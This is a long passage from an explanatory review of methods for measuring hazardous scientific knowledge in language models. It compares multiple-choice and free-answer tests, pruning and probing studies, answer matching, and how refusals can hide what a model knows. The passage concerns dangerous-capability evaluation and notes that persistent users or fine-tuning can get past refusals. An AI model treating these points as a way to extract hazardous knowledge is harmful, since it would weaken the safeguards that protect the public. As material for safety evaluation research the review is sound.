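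That family difference matters for interpreting the medical and WMDP results. Gemma-3 4B kept the smallest share of its above-chance score on WMDP, and Qwen 3.5 9B lost the most points among the general-purpose models in the medical study. If models from these families are weak at recall for their size, their results would exaggerate the effect of small size.

The same decline continues well below a billion parameters. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with versions trained to avoid memorizing facts. On LAMA, a test of simple facts, the ordinary SmolLM models scored 12.5% with 135 million parameters, 20.8% with 360 million and 34.7% with 1.7 billion, all without supporting text. Two other ordinary versions of the largest model scored 27.3% and 33.8%, so size was not the only influence.

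*NanoKnow* (2026) found a similar rise with size among nanochat models, and also tested them with a passage containing the answer. On one set of questions, the passage multiplied the average accuracy of the smallest size by 2.4 and that of the largest by 1.9. On another, the factors were 4.4 and 2.6. Small models gained relatively more from the passage, as one would expect if they kept a smaller share of their accuracy when the answer options were removed. But a low starting score also makes a large multiple easier to reach, and finding an answer in a passage is a different task from choosing one of four.

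None of these results shows by itself that the gap between choosing and producing widens as models shrink. Recognition also gets worse, so a tester needs to know whether free recall falls faster. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a common test of short factual answers, isolates what models remember, since they answer almost perfectly once they can use tools. But its main results compare large commercial models, so they don't settle the question either.

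*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing the same facts with several kinds of question. The researchers tested 13 models, including Gemma 3 at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. For each fact, they wrote two tasks that supply the original passage leading up to it, four direct questions without the passage, and multiple-choice versions of those questions.

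A fact counts as encoded (stored in the model) if the model gets either passage task right in more than half of its gradable attempts. It counts as known only if the model meets the same standard on all four direct questions. Two ask which band played its first gig at the club, and two ask where the band played it, so the model has to recall the fact in both directions.

Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues found that larger size helps models encode more facts but does not necessarily improve their recall of the facts they have encoded. At most 15% of the facts could be encoded but not recalled in the smallest Gemma model, compared with up to 77% in the largest. Larger models may therefore encode more facts that they can't recall, even though they also recall more facts overall.

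However, a model might recognize a fact it has not encoded. It could fail to complete a passage about Oasis and still pick the band from a list of four because the other three seem less likely. The figures limit how many encoded facts a small model can fail to recall, but not how far its multiple-choice score can exceed its free recall.

### Why the gap can shrink at the smallest sizes

Very weak models have little above-chance score to lose when the options are removed. A model that scores 25% on a four-option test, for example, has none. The gap, corrected for guessing, should therefore shrink towards zero among the smallest models, even if it widens over part of the size range.

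The smallest models may also reach that point because they can't handle the question format. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested models' language judgements both by comparing the probabilities they gave to pieces of text and by prompting them for a judgement. In the languages with the most training text, accuracy was 47.3 points higher by probability than by prompt for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model, but only 7.0 points higher for the 27-billion-parameter one.

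Instruction-tuned models with four or eight billion parameters can usually handle the multiple-choice format, so the medical comparison mainly reflects how much of what they recognize they can also produce. For a base model with one billion parameters, trouble with the format could matter more by lowering its score with options. A small drop without options would therefore not show that the model is good at producing answers.

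Compression can also remove a model's ability to pick the right answer. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benchmark Illusion* that, after researchers deleted some of the weights from Qwen3 models, the smaller models lost this ability more often than the larger ones.

### Choosing and explaining in bioengineering

Short-answer scores still leave out much of what a user might want, such as an explanation of why an answer is right. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) tested models on both choosing and explaining answers, using questions from 22 bioengineering research groups. After an audit, they kept 359 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 90%, and GPT-OSS 20B scored 85%. Even Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, scored 80%.

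After a model had chosen an answer, Ye and colleagues asked it to explain why each of the four options was right or wrong. Software then scored how similar each explanation was in meaning to an expert's. The most accurate models' scores generally centred around 0.5. Qwen 3.5 9B and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 0.8B chose answers comparatively well, but their similarity scores were lower on average and more variable. Ye and colleagues describe this as a feature of the Qwen family, not of small models in general.

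The result is suggestive at best. The models had already seen the options, so their explanations don't measure free recall. Ye and colleagues also haven't checked the similarity scores against human judgements of quality. An explanation might score low because it is shorter than the expert's or is structured differently, and small models may be more likely to get the required structure wrong.

The benchmark also includes 218 tasks in which a model receives a research article without its abstract and has to write the abstract. In one article, researchers found that growing stem cells on soft surfaces suppressed behaviour that leads to scarring. Gemma-3 4B wrote that cells grown on soft surfaces kept more of that behaviour, then contradicted itself later in the abstract. Its abstract scored 0.38 for similarity to the original, while a larger model's scored 0.69. Different articles on the same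 research question score 0.43 on average.

This example shows that a small model can be given the relevant facts and still write an unreliable account of them. Ye and colleagues present it as an example of a low score, so it doesn't show how often Gemma-3 4B makes such mistakes. Neither a multiple-choice score nor a short free answer would reveal them. The task is harder for a model that must also recall the facts.

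None of the studies discussed here measured free recall of hazardous knowledge across model sizes. O'Brien and colleagues' cloze scores are the closest evidence, but they cover a narrow range of sizes and still depend on candidate answers. A better test would use several sizes of one model family, trained on the same data, and compare their scores on the same questions with and without answer options. It would exclude questions that only make sense with the options. It would also need to hold the amount of reasoning constant, so that a small model's lower score without options would not simply reflect shorter reasoning.

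## Whether an answer a model cannot produce is missing or only outranked

Suppose a model picks "iron" from a list of options for the main material of the Earth's core, but writes "magma" when it has no list. It may never have stored the fact, and picked "iron" because the other options seemed less likely. Or it may have stored the fact but given "magma" a slightly higher probability. If the question were hazardous, the first explanation would be somewhat reassuring to a developer, because a user would get the right answer only by luck. The second would be less reassuring, because another attempt or a small change of wording might produce the right answer.

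A single reply can't distinguish these cases. Testers often use greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most probable token at every step and so gives the same reply each time. If "magma" has a probability of 40% and "iron" 25%, the greedy reply is always "magma". The tester can instead sample, which means drawing replies at random according to their probabilities. If the right answer has probability q, the chance that at least one of n sampled replies is right is

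1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the chance q that a sample includes "iron" is 25%, at least one of ten samples will include it 94% of the time. If q is 1%, this falls to 10%. The greedy score is zero in both cases.

### The same questions before and after pruning

It is easier to tell a missing answer from an outranked one if the model could once produce the answer. Wen and colleagues created such cases by pruning Qwen3-8B, which meant deleting half its weights, without retraining it. They asked it the same 200 questions in each of nine languages, in three formats, before and after pruning.

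| Format | What the model had to do | Normalized drop after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | Write the answer with no candidates | 0.21 |
| Candidates shown | Write the answer after seeing it listed with three wrong ones | 0.10 |
| Option scoring | Give the correct answer a higher probability than three wrong ones | 0.05 |

Option scoring resembles the cloze format. The normalized drop is the accuracy lost divided by the most the model could have lost in that format. In option scoring, for example, pruning lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 86.8%, a loss of about 5% of the 65 points by which the model had beaten chance. By this measure, pruning did about four times as much damage to free answers as to option scoring.

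Wen and colleagues also tracked the individual questions that the original model had answered correctly both freely and in option scoring. For about 28% of these, the pruned model could still recognize the correct answer but no longer produce it. The share ranged from 12% in English to 50% in Bengali, with Swahili at 39%.

Listing candidate answers could help just by showing what kind of answer the question calls for. To test this, the researchers listed only the three wrong answers. Accuracy was 42.2%, slightly lower than the 46.9% without a list, and it reached 75.8% only when the list included the correct answer. Using wrong answers spelled more like the correct one also made little difference to the share of answers that were recognized but not produced, though wrong answers closer in meaning might have been harder to reject.

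### Where the lost answers went

Qwen3-8B ranks 151,936 tokens by probability at each step. For answers the pruned model recognized but no longer produced, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5. The median was 17 for questions the original model had already got wrong. Most of the lost answers had therefore dropped only a few ranks.

Some of the answers counted as lost may not have been wrong. One question asked when the Azores were discovered. The original model answered "Around 1427". The pruned model answered "the 15th century" and ranked the first token of the expected answer third. Wen and colleagues counted the second reply as an error because their grading program looked for the reference answer in the text. But 1427 is in the fifteenth century, so the pruned model was only less precise. If many of the lost answers are like this, the study overstates how much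 pruning harmed free answers.

Sampling also suggests that the pruned model could still produce many of the answers it missed. On 100 of the questions in each language, greedy accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% after pruning, but the share of questions with at least one correct reply among ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The pruned model's greedy reply was wrong on 560 questions, and ten samples included the right answer for 30.2% of them. When Wen and colleagues repeated the sampling with five random seeds, the average was 31.4%, compared with 19.5% for the original model on the questions it had failed.

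Even so, ten samples missed the right answer in about 70% of the pruned model's failures. Recovery was 59% in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Bengali also had a very high share of answers the model could recognize but not produce, so a model that recognizes an answer is not always close to producing it.

A larger limitation for measuring hazardous knowledge is that each question came with a passage to answer it from. The model could find the date explorers reached the Azores in the passage without having to remember it. The study therefore tests whether a model can produce an answer more than whether it has stored one. The passage may also make recovery by sampling easier, because a model that tries several phrases from a short text has a fair chance of including the right one.

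### Pruning models of different sizes

The medical comparison suggested that smaller models keep a smaller share of their answers when the options are removed. This may be because their correct answers are more easily outranked. If so, pruning should have hurt the smallest models' free answers more than their option scoring. But when Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8B and 14B models lost free answers while largely keeping their accuracy in option scoring. The smaller ones lost at least as much accuracy in option scoring as in free answers.

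This counts against the idea that the gap between choosing and producing simply widens as models shrink. In the smaller Qwen models, the damage from pruning showed up in multiple-choice scores. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models may store the same information in more than one place, so enough survives pruning for the model to recognize the right answer. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not look for the stored information.

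The pattern may be specific to Qwen. Phi-3-mini has only 3.8 billion parameters, but after pruning it could still recognize but no longer produce 49.6% of the answers it had got right in both formats before. The figure was 38.7% for Mistral-7B and 28.1% for Qwen3-8B, although the prompts for Qwen3-8B were in a different style.

A pruned model also differs from a small one. Training adjusts all of a small model's weights to work together, while this kind of pruning removes weights from a trained model without adjusting the rest. The experiment also tracks only answers that a model could produce before pruning, and a small model may never have learned many of the answers it fails to give. The size sweep therefore shows how well models of different sizes withstand pruning, which is only indirect evidence about unpruned small models. It is more directly relevant to a developer who compresses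 a model to fit on a phone and then checks it only with multiple-choice questions.

### Failures to recall an answer without a passage

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, also looked for outranked answers, but in models that had to rely on memory. They gave general-knowledge questions without passages to 16 instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They then supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. They left out one-token answers, since the hint would have been the whole answer.

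The hint corrected 40% to 50% of most models' errors, but only 22% to 33% for the three weakest, which had one billion parameters or fewer. Among the other models, size made little difference. The hint corrected 44% of errors for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 47% for one with 70 billion.

These percentages overstate the models' knowledge because the hint also makes the answer easier to guess. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris on learning that its name starts with P. To separate knowledge from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. The model had initially assigned the two tokens about the same probability of starting its answer. Four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters changed their answers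 about as often after the wrong hint as after the right one. But they continued more confidently from the right hint in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore had some knowledge of the answers, though much less than the number of corrected errors suggests.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how probable the right answer was when a model gave a wrong one. They added up the probabilities of the first tokens that could begin an accepted answer. The total was at least 20% in 16% of the errors made by instruction-tuned models with about one billion parameters, and in 47% of those made by an instruction-tuned model with 70 billion. By this measure, outranked answers make up a smaller share of small models' errors than of large models' errors.

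However, a matching first token is weak evidence, because "Adam" can begin Adam Smith or Adam Levine. In about 80% of these cases, the model started with an acceptable token but went on to a different answer. In the stricter cases, the model started with another token even though the acceptable ones had a total probability of at least 20%. These stricter cases made up about 3% of errors for the models with about one billion parameters, 6% to 9% for those with eight or nine billion, and 10% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

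The two studies disagree about whether size matters among models with more than a few billion parameters. They may differ because a hint can bring out an answer that had almost no chance of appearing, while Yeom and colleagues count only answers whose first tokens were already fairly probable. Both studies found fewer recoverable answers among the weakest models' errors.

How well known a fact is also matters. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited and least visited Wikipedia pages in their sample. The largest commercial models had stored the obscure facts almost as often as the popular ones but were much worse at recalling them. In Gemma 3 4B, the gap in storage between popular and obscure facts was much larger. Specialist facts about hazardous biology are probably more like the obscure facts than the popular ones. So when a small model fails to produce such a fact,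 the fact is more likely to be missing than it would be if a large model failed.

### Near misses inside the model

The evidence so far comes from models' written answers and token probabilities. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, looked inside four small instruction-tuned models while they answered questions such as which country a person is a citizen of. The 2,256 questions shared 62 possible answers, so each answer was correct for many questions. Rana calls a wrong free answer a near miss if the model picked the right option in at least three of four orderings of a multiple-choice version, and a gap otherwise.

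Near misses made up 60% of wrong answers for Llama-3.1-8B, 54% for Qwen2.5-7B and 52% for Gemma-2-9B, but only 6% for Llama-3.2-1B. Blind guessing would produce about 5%, since the chance of being right at least three times out of four is

4 × 0.25³ × 0.75 + 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.05

The smallest model therefore showed almost no sign of recognizing answers it could not produce. But it had answered 48% of the questions correctly without options, so part of the problem may be how it handles multiple choice. A model that always picks the option in the same position is right in only one of the four orderings, so it can never score a near miss, even on questions whose answers it has learned.

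In the three larger models, some near misses may come from ruling out the other options. Rana's internal measurements help here because they come from the version without options. For each answer, Rana averaged the model's internal state over all the questions where the model gave that answer. This produced a typical pattern for "Argentina", another for "Chile", and so on. Rana then ranked the patterns by how closely they matched the model's internal state on a question it got wrong.

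The pattern for the right answer had a median rank of 1 or 2 for near misses, depending on the model, and 4 to 8 for gaps. The right answer therefore often ranked near the top before the model had seen any options. But a vague association could also put Argentina near the top of a list of 24 countries, so a high rank is better evidence that the answer was outranked than that the fact was securely stored.

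Rana also changed the models' internal states, replacing the typical pattern for the wrong answer with the one for the right answer. Late in the network, this made the models give the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% for random changes of the same size. But moving the state towards a randomly chosen third answer produced that answer in 82% to 95% of cases, so the result shows that these patterns influence what a model writes, not that the model knew the right answer.

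### Whether a classifier finds knowledge that the model can use

Some researchers train a simple classifier to read the right answer from a model's internal state. If the classifier is right more often than the model, the model may contain knowledge that its answers don't reflect. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, made this comparison for two small models answering multiple-choice questions.

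| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Classifier's lead | Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | 21.3 points | 56.7% | 19.6 points |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2% | 0.2 points | 54.7% | 0.2 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 points | 85.0% | 0.2 points |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3% | −0.3 points | 75.7% | 0.0 points |

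The lead is large on TruthfulQA but close to zero on the tests of scientific knowledge, which are more like WMDP. Even the TruthfulQA result may not reveal hidden knowledge, because the BenchMarker study found that strong models can often pick the right option on that test without seeing the question. A classifier trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled internal states could learn to detect whatever makes the right options stand out.

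Park and colleagues also tested whether the models could use the information the classifier had detected. They adjusted Qwen 2.5 7B's internal state to agree with the classifier while it answered TruthfulQA questions without options. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points, from 41.7% to 44.2%, far less than the classifier's 21-point lead on the multiple-choice version.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence of hidden knowledge. They asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, book authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 replies to each question and trained a classifier to judge from a model's internal state whether an answer was correct. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong reply once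 the researchers added it to the list.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. It never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", but the classifier ranked that answer first and "Volvo" second. However, the question contains the word "Volvo", so the classifier could have favoured a matching name without any knowledge of buses.

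The classifier did little to help the models use this knowledge. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right on average, and letting the classifier choose among the model's own replies raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% only when the researchers added the correct answer to those replies. The extra eight points therefore come from recognition, even though the measurement takes place inside the model, and a user without the answer couldn't get it this way. Further training might make some of this knowledge available in free answers, so a developer releasing a model for others to modify can't ignore it.

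### Who benefits from an outranked answer

An outranked answer is more useful to someone who can check it. The table shows how much this matters, giving the average accuracy of Gekhman and colleagues' three models with different ways of choosing the final answer.

| Final answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The greedy reply | 21.2% |
| A random choice from the 1,000 sampled replies | 13.3% |
| The most frequent reply | 22.0% |
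| The reply that a perfect checker would choose | 44.3% |

A user who could recognize every correct answer would get twice as many from the samples as from the greedy replies. A user who couldn't would gain almost nothing by taking the most frequent reply, and would do worse by choosing at random. Repeating a question doesn't help this user when a wrong answer is more probable than the right one. If the wrong answer "magma" has a probability of 40% and the right answer "iron" has 25%, more samples only make "magma" more certain to be the most frequent reply.

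The 44.3% is also an upper limit that real users would not reach, since few would read 1,000 replies and judge them all correctly. It includes lucky guesses too, as Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge. In those cases, only the checker knows which answer is right. For example, if a model knew nothing about a song and guessed evenly among 50 record labels, ten samples would include the right one 18% of the time, and 100 samples would include it 87% of the time.

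A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a wrong answer is a near miss or a gap. In Rana's test, confidence identified the near miss in a random pair of wrong answers, one of each kind, 49% to 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. The right answer's rank inside the model identified it 75% to 82% of the time, but calculating that rank requires already knowing the answer. A user who sees only the wrong answer "magma" can't tell whether the model was close to producing the right one, "iron", or lacked it.

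Calderon and colleagues found that asking Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters to reason in writing made them more likely to give at least one right answer in eight attempts, but less likely to be right consistently. The greater variety would help someone who could check the answers, but could hurt someone who relied on a single reply.

A test of free recall needs to specify which user it represents. Accuracy on a single reply estimates how often someone who can't check the answers would get a right one. The share of questions with at least one right reply among several gives an upper limit for someone who can check. That share rises with the number of replies even if the model is guessing, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many replies were sampled and roughly how often guesses would succeed.

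## What free-answer tests of hazardous knowledge add, and how they fail

A free-answer test removes the help that a list of options provides, so its score should be closer to what a user could get from a model. But the score can be as misleading as a multiple-choice score if the tester marks replies unreliably or the model refuses to answer.

### How answer matching works

In answer matching, the model under test receives only the question and writes a reply. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and outputs 1 if the reply matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The test score is the share of replies scored 1.

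Chandak and colleagues told their matchers to check only whether a reply matched the reference answer, not whether it was correct. A reply must contain everything in the reference, in any wording, but it can add to it or be more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog". Numbers match if they differ by less than 1%. By these rules, "mostly iron, with some nickel" matches "iron".

The matcher only has to recognize that two phrases mean the same thing, which even a small model can do without knowing the answer itself. On the MATH problems, a Qwen3 matcher with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with the rule-based check, with a Scott's π of 0.97, compared with 0.26 for multiple choice. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 when it had to judge the answers without a reference. Testers of hazardous knowledge can therefore run a small matcher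 privately instead of sending dangerous replies to another company.

Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π because a simple percentage can flatter a useless grader. If a model gets 70% of questions right, a grader that marks every answer correct will agree with the truth 70% of the time. The formula is

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the two sets of marks are "correct" on average. For the useless grader, that average is 85%, so Pₑ is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 and π is about −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

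A method can also get the average score right but misgrade individual questions. Chandak and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B each option for a MATH problem separately, and counted the problem as solved only if the model accepted the right option and rejected the others. This gave a score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43. The two methods often credited the model with solving different problems.

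MATH answers are mostly numbers and formulas, so the researchers also tried answer matching on questions with answers in words. Two of them, using web searches and calculators, marked four large models' replies, 800 to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA-Diamond questions. They kept the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had only one right answer. On these, recent large matchers agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple choice agreed less well with the human markers, as did models that judged replies without a reference answer.

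This is good evidence that a matcher can apply a reference answer much as a person would, but it doesn't show that the reference is complete, because the human markers used the same one. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague reply or a list of guesses. A small model that answered "iron, nickel or magnesium" might get an undeserved mark, since a user would still have to choose among the three.

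### Questions that depend on their options

Many multiple-choice questions cannot be used without their options. O'Brien and colleagues left 197 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions out of their cloze test. Some of these had options such as "all of the above" or "both A and C". Others asked which option was the most extreme in some way, or which best described something. A harmless equivalent is "Which of these metals has the highest melting point?", where the answer is iron if the options are iron, nickel and lead, but tungsten if no options are given.

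Some of the remaining 1,076 questions would probably fail as free-answer questions too, because a cloze test still supplies the candidate answers. "What is a metal found in the Earth's core?" works in cloze format if nickel is the only metal among the candidates, but a model answering freely could also correctly write "iron".

Chandak and colleagues' filtering gives a rough idea of how many of WMDP's biology questions might be usable without their answer options. DeepSeek V3 rated about 5,500 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions as clearly answerable without options, and the human markers then kept 493 of a sample of 800. Together, the two filters keep about 28%. For GPQA-Diamond, the markers kept 126 of 198 questions, or 64%. If the share for WMDP fell in this range, between about 360 and 810 of its biology questions would be usable. The lower figure may be too pessimistic, since MMLU-Pro is so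 large that the researchers could use a strict first filter and still have enough questions left.

Testers can also rewrite questions instead of discarding them. For *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge, a language model turned 1,050 multiple-choice items into open questions. Each new question had to test the same point, give no hint of the answer and have a definite, checkable answer. Where the original asked for several correct statements, the new version stated how many points the reply should contain. By these rules, the question about a metal in the Earth's core could become "What are the two main metals in the Earth's core?" The new question is clearer but asks for more than the original, so removing the options wouldn't be the only cause of a lower score.

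### Refusals and strict marking

A model can score low on a free-answer test because it refuses to answer. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assessed the risks of releasing the gpt-oss models for anyone to download. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describes a long-answer test about biological threats on which experts score about 20%. OpenAI's released models score about 0% because they always refuse. These models aren't small (the two gpt-oss models have about 20 and 120 billion parameters), but any model trained to refuse could get the same result.

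The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two, scored 86% on WMDP's biology questions and refused only 0.6% of them. A reader who saw only its long-answer score might think it knew nothing about hazardous biology, and the WMDP score alone wouldn't reveal that it refuses direct requests. The refusals show how the released model behaves, but not what it knows. That distinction matters most for downloadable models, because users can change their behaviour.

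*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for evaluating downloadable models, uses letter scoring because it avoids this problem. Free-answer tests have no equivalent method, because a refusal contains no answer to grade.

Milder questions draw fewer refusals. Wallace and colleagues saw substantial refusals on only one of their main biology tests, which required long answers, and most of the others asked about harmless laboratory work. But models also refuse some harmless requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company's large downloadable model complied with 81.5% of the harmless requests in its safety tests.

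A tester should therefore report refusals separately. Suppose a small model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 18 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 18% if the tester counts refusals as errors and 30% if the tester leaves them out. The model might have been able to answer all or none of the 40 questions it refused, so the share of the 100 questions it could answer is somewhere between 18% and 58%.

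Narrow reference answers also lower scores. If the reference is "iron and nickel", the matcher will reject "iron" because it leaves out nickel. If a question has several right answers and the reference contains only one, a model can give a correct answer and get no credit. Chandak and colleagues suggest listing every right answer, but this takes an expert's time and the list may still miss some.

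Marking each answer as right or wrong also hides partial knowledge. One MMLU-Pro problem is to find the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands slowly at a constant temperature. The reference answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma-3 27B correctly calculated the gain for the gas but left out the surroundings. Marking its answer wrong is fair if the test is meant to estimate how often a user would get the right answer, but it understates the model's knowledge of physics.

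### Formats that ask for more than one choice

Tests can also use formats other than free answers and four-option multiple choice. Wallace and colleagues describe several biology tests in different formats, four of which appear below with human experts' scores.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Choose one answer from a list | 80% for the experts' most common answer |
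| Virology Capabilities Test | Select every correct statement from a list | 22% for the average expert |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Find the error in a laboratory protocol and give a short answer | 54% for an expert at the 80th percentile |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write a long answer, which a model grades with a marking scheme | About 20% |

The expert scores are not comparable. One uses the experts' most common answer, which pools their knowledge and usually beats a typical individual. Another uses an expert at the 80th percentile, who did better than most of the group. The 22% comes from the original Virology Capabilities Test, which includes images, but OpenAI used only 101 questions that don't need them. A developer's claim that a model "outperforms experts" could therefore mean something different for each test.

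OpenAI also built a new short-answer test, TroubleshootingBench, that makes memorized answers less useful. Biologists with doctorates wrote out laboratory protocols that they had used and that weren't available online. They then introduced an error into a step, described the result, and asked what had gone wrong. The answers can't have been in a model's training data, as the answers to many of WMDP's biology questions may have been. The drawback is that the comparison with experts used only 52 questions, so a score of 30% would have a standard error of more than six percentage points.

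In the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, blind guessing hardly ever works. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used this test and two others in the same format. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and a model has to identify all the correct ones. With n statements, a model that marks each one true or false at random gets the whole set right with probability

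(1/2)ⁿ

Random guessing would get a question fully right 6.3% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. On a test with equal numbers of questions of each length from four to ten, it would average about 1.8%, compared with 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions.

Partial knowledge also earns much less credit in this format. If a model judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets every statement right on 41% of questions with four statements and 11% of questions with ten. Likewise, an expert who judged 78% of statements correctly would score about 22% on questions with six statements. A model can therefore know a good deal and still score low. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct set, which gives credit for answers that are nearly right.

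Chandak and colleagues point out that allowing several correct options forces a model to judge each one separately. It can't look for the best of four or pick the odd one out, because it isn't told how many are right. When they had Qwen models judge options separately on MMLU-Pro and MATH, the overall scores were close to the free-answer scores, although the smaller models were worse at judging. The format may therefore be particularly hard on small models. It also still tests recognition, so a model might accept the statement that the Earth's core contains nickel but never mention nickel if a user asked what the core contains.

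### From correct facts to a usable procedure

Even a correct short answer gives a user only one fact, while a procedure may need many. Suppose that an answer contains ten details, each with an 80% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11%. A marking scheme that gives one point for each detail would still award such answers 80% on average. The score could look impressive even though about nine in ten answers contained at least one error.

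Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to work out how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of success falls to s after about

ln(s)/ln(p)

steps. With s set at 50%, that is about three steps at 80% accuracy, between six and seven at 90%, and 69 at 99%. Small differences on single questions can therefore become large ones in long answers. If a small model gets each detail right 80% of the time and a large one 90%, the large model will get ten out of ten right 35% of the time, more than three times as often.

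The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. Real errors probably cluster, because a model knows some topics better than others. If it gets 95% of details right on half of all topics and 65% on the other half, its average is still 80%, but it would get all ten details right about 31% of the time, almost always on the topics it knows well. The 11% figure is therefore too low overall and far too high for the model's weak topics.

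Accuracy can also fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested this on a harmless task with Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, then named one word at a time and had the model keep a running total. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first step. But within 15 steps, fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of mistakes, and smaller models failed sooner. A constant 99% accuracy per step would have left 86% of runs free of mistakes after 15 steps.

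Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers put more errors into the record of earlier steps, the models made more errors later. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. The models could look up every number, so the exercise didn't require recall and doesn't show how quickly a factual answer would deteriorate. But it suggests that testing facts one at a time could overstate how many a small model would get right in a long answer.

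*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors don't build up as uniformly as the simple formula implies. Models can make small mistakes and still write coherently. Taking the most common answer from several attempts can also improve a model's reasoning, which would be hard to explain if every attempt accumulated errors in the same way. This helps less with missing facts, because a model that lacks a fact tends to make similar errors each time.

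### Tests with human users

Zhang and colleagues measured what people achieved with models instead of what models wrote on their own, because a person using a model can ask follow-up questions, compare several models and check answers elsewhere. Their participants were novices with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. All could use the internet, but only some could also use language models. Ten people without a science background took the written tests, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 with science and programming experience worked on longer computer tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours.

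Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, because 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts who could use the internet but not models scored 22.2%. Luck could account for much of a score as low as 5.1%.

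The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. Apparently the novices either weren't getting the best answers out of the models or weren't recognizing them. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

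In the same study, about 90% of participants with access to models did not indicate that safeguards had made it hard to get the information they wanted. A test that counts every refusal as missing knowledge could therefore understate what a persistent user would obtain.

Although the novices could use the models freely, they had to select from listed answers on five of the eight benchmarks. The results show that models help people choose correctly, but are weaker evidence about whether people could find the same information without a list. The models named in the study were all leading commercial ones, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and none was small.

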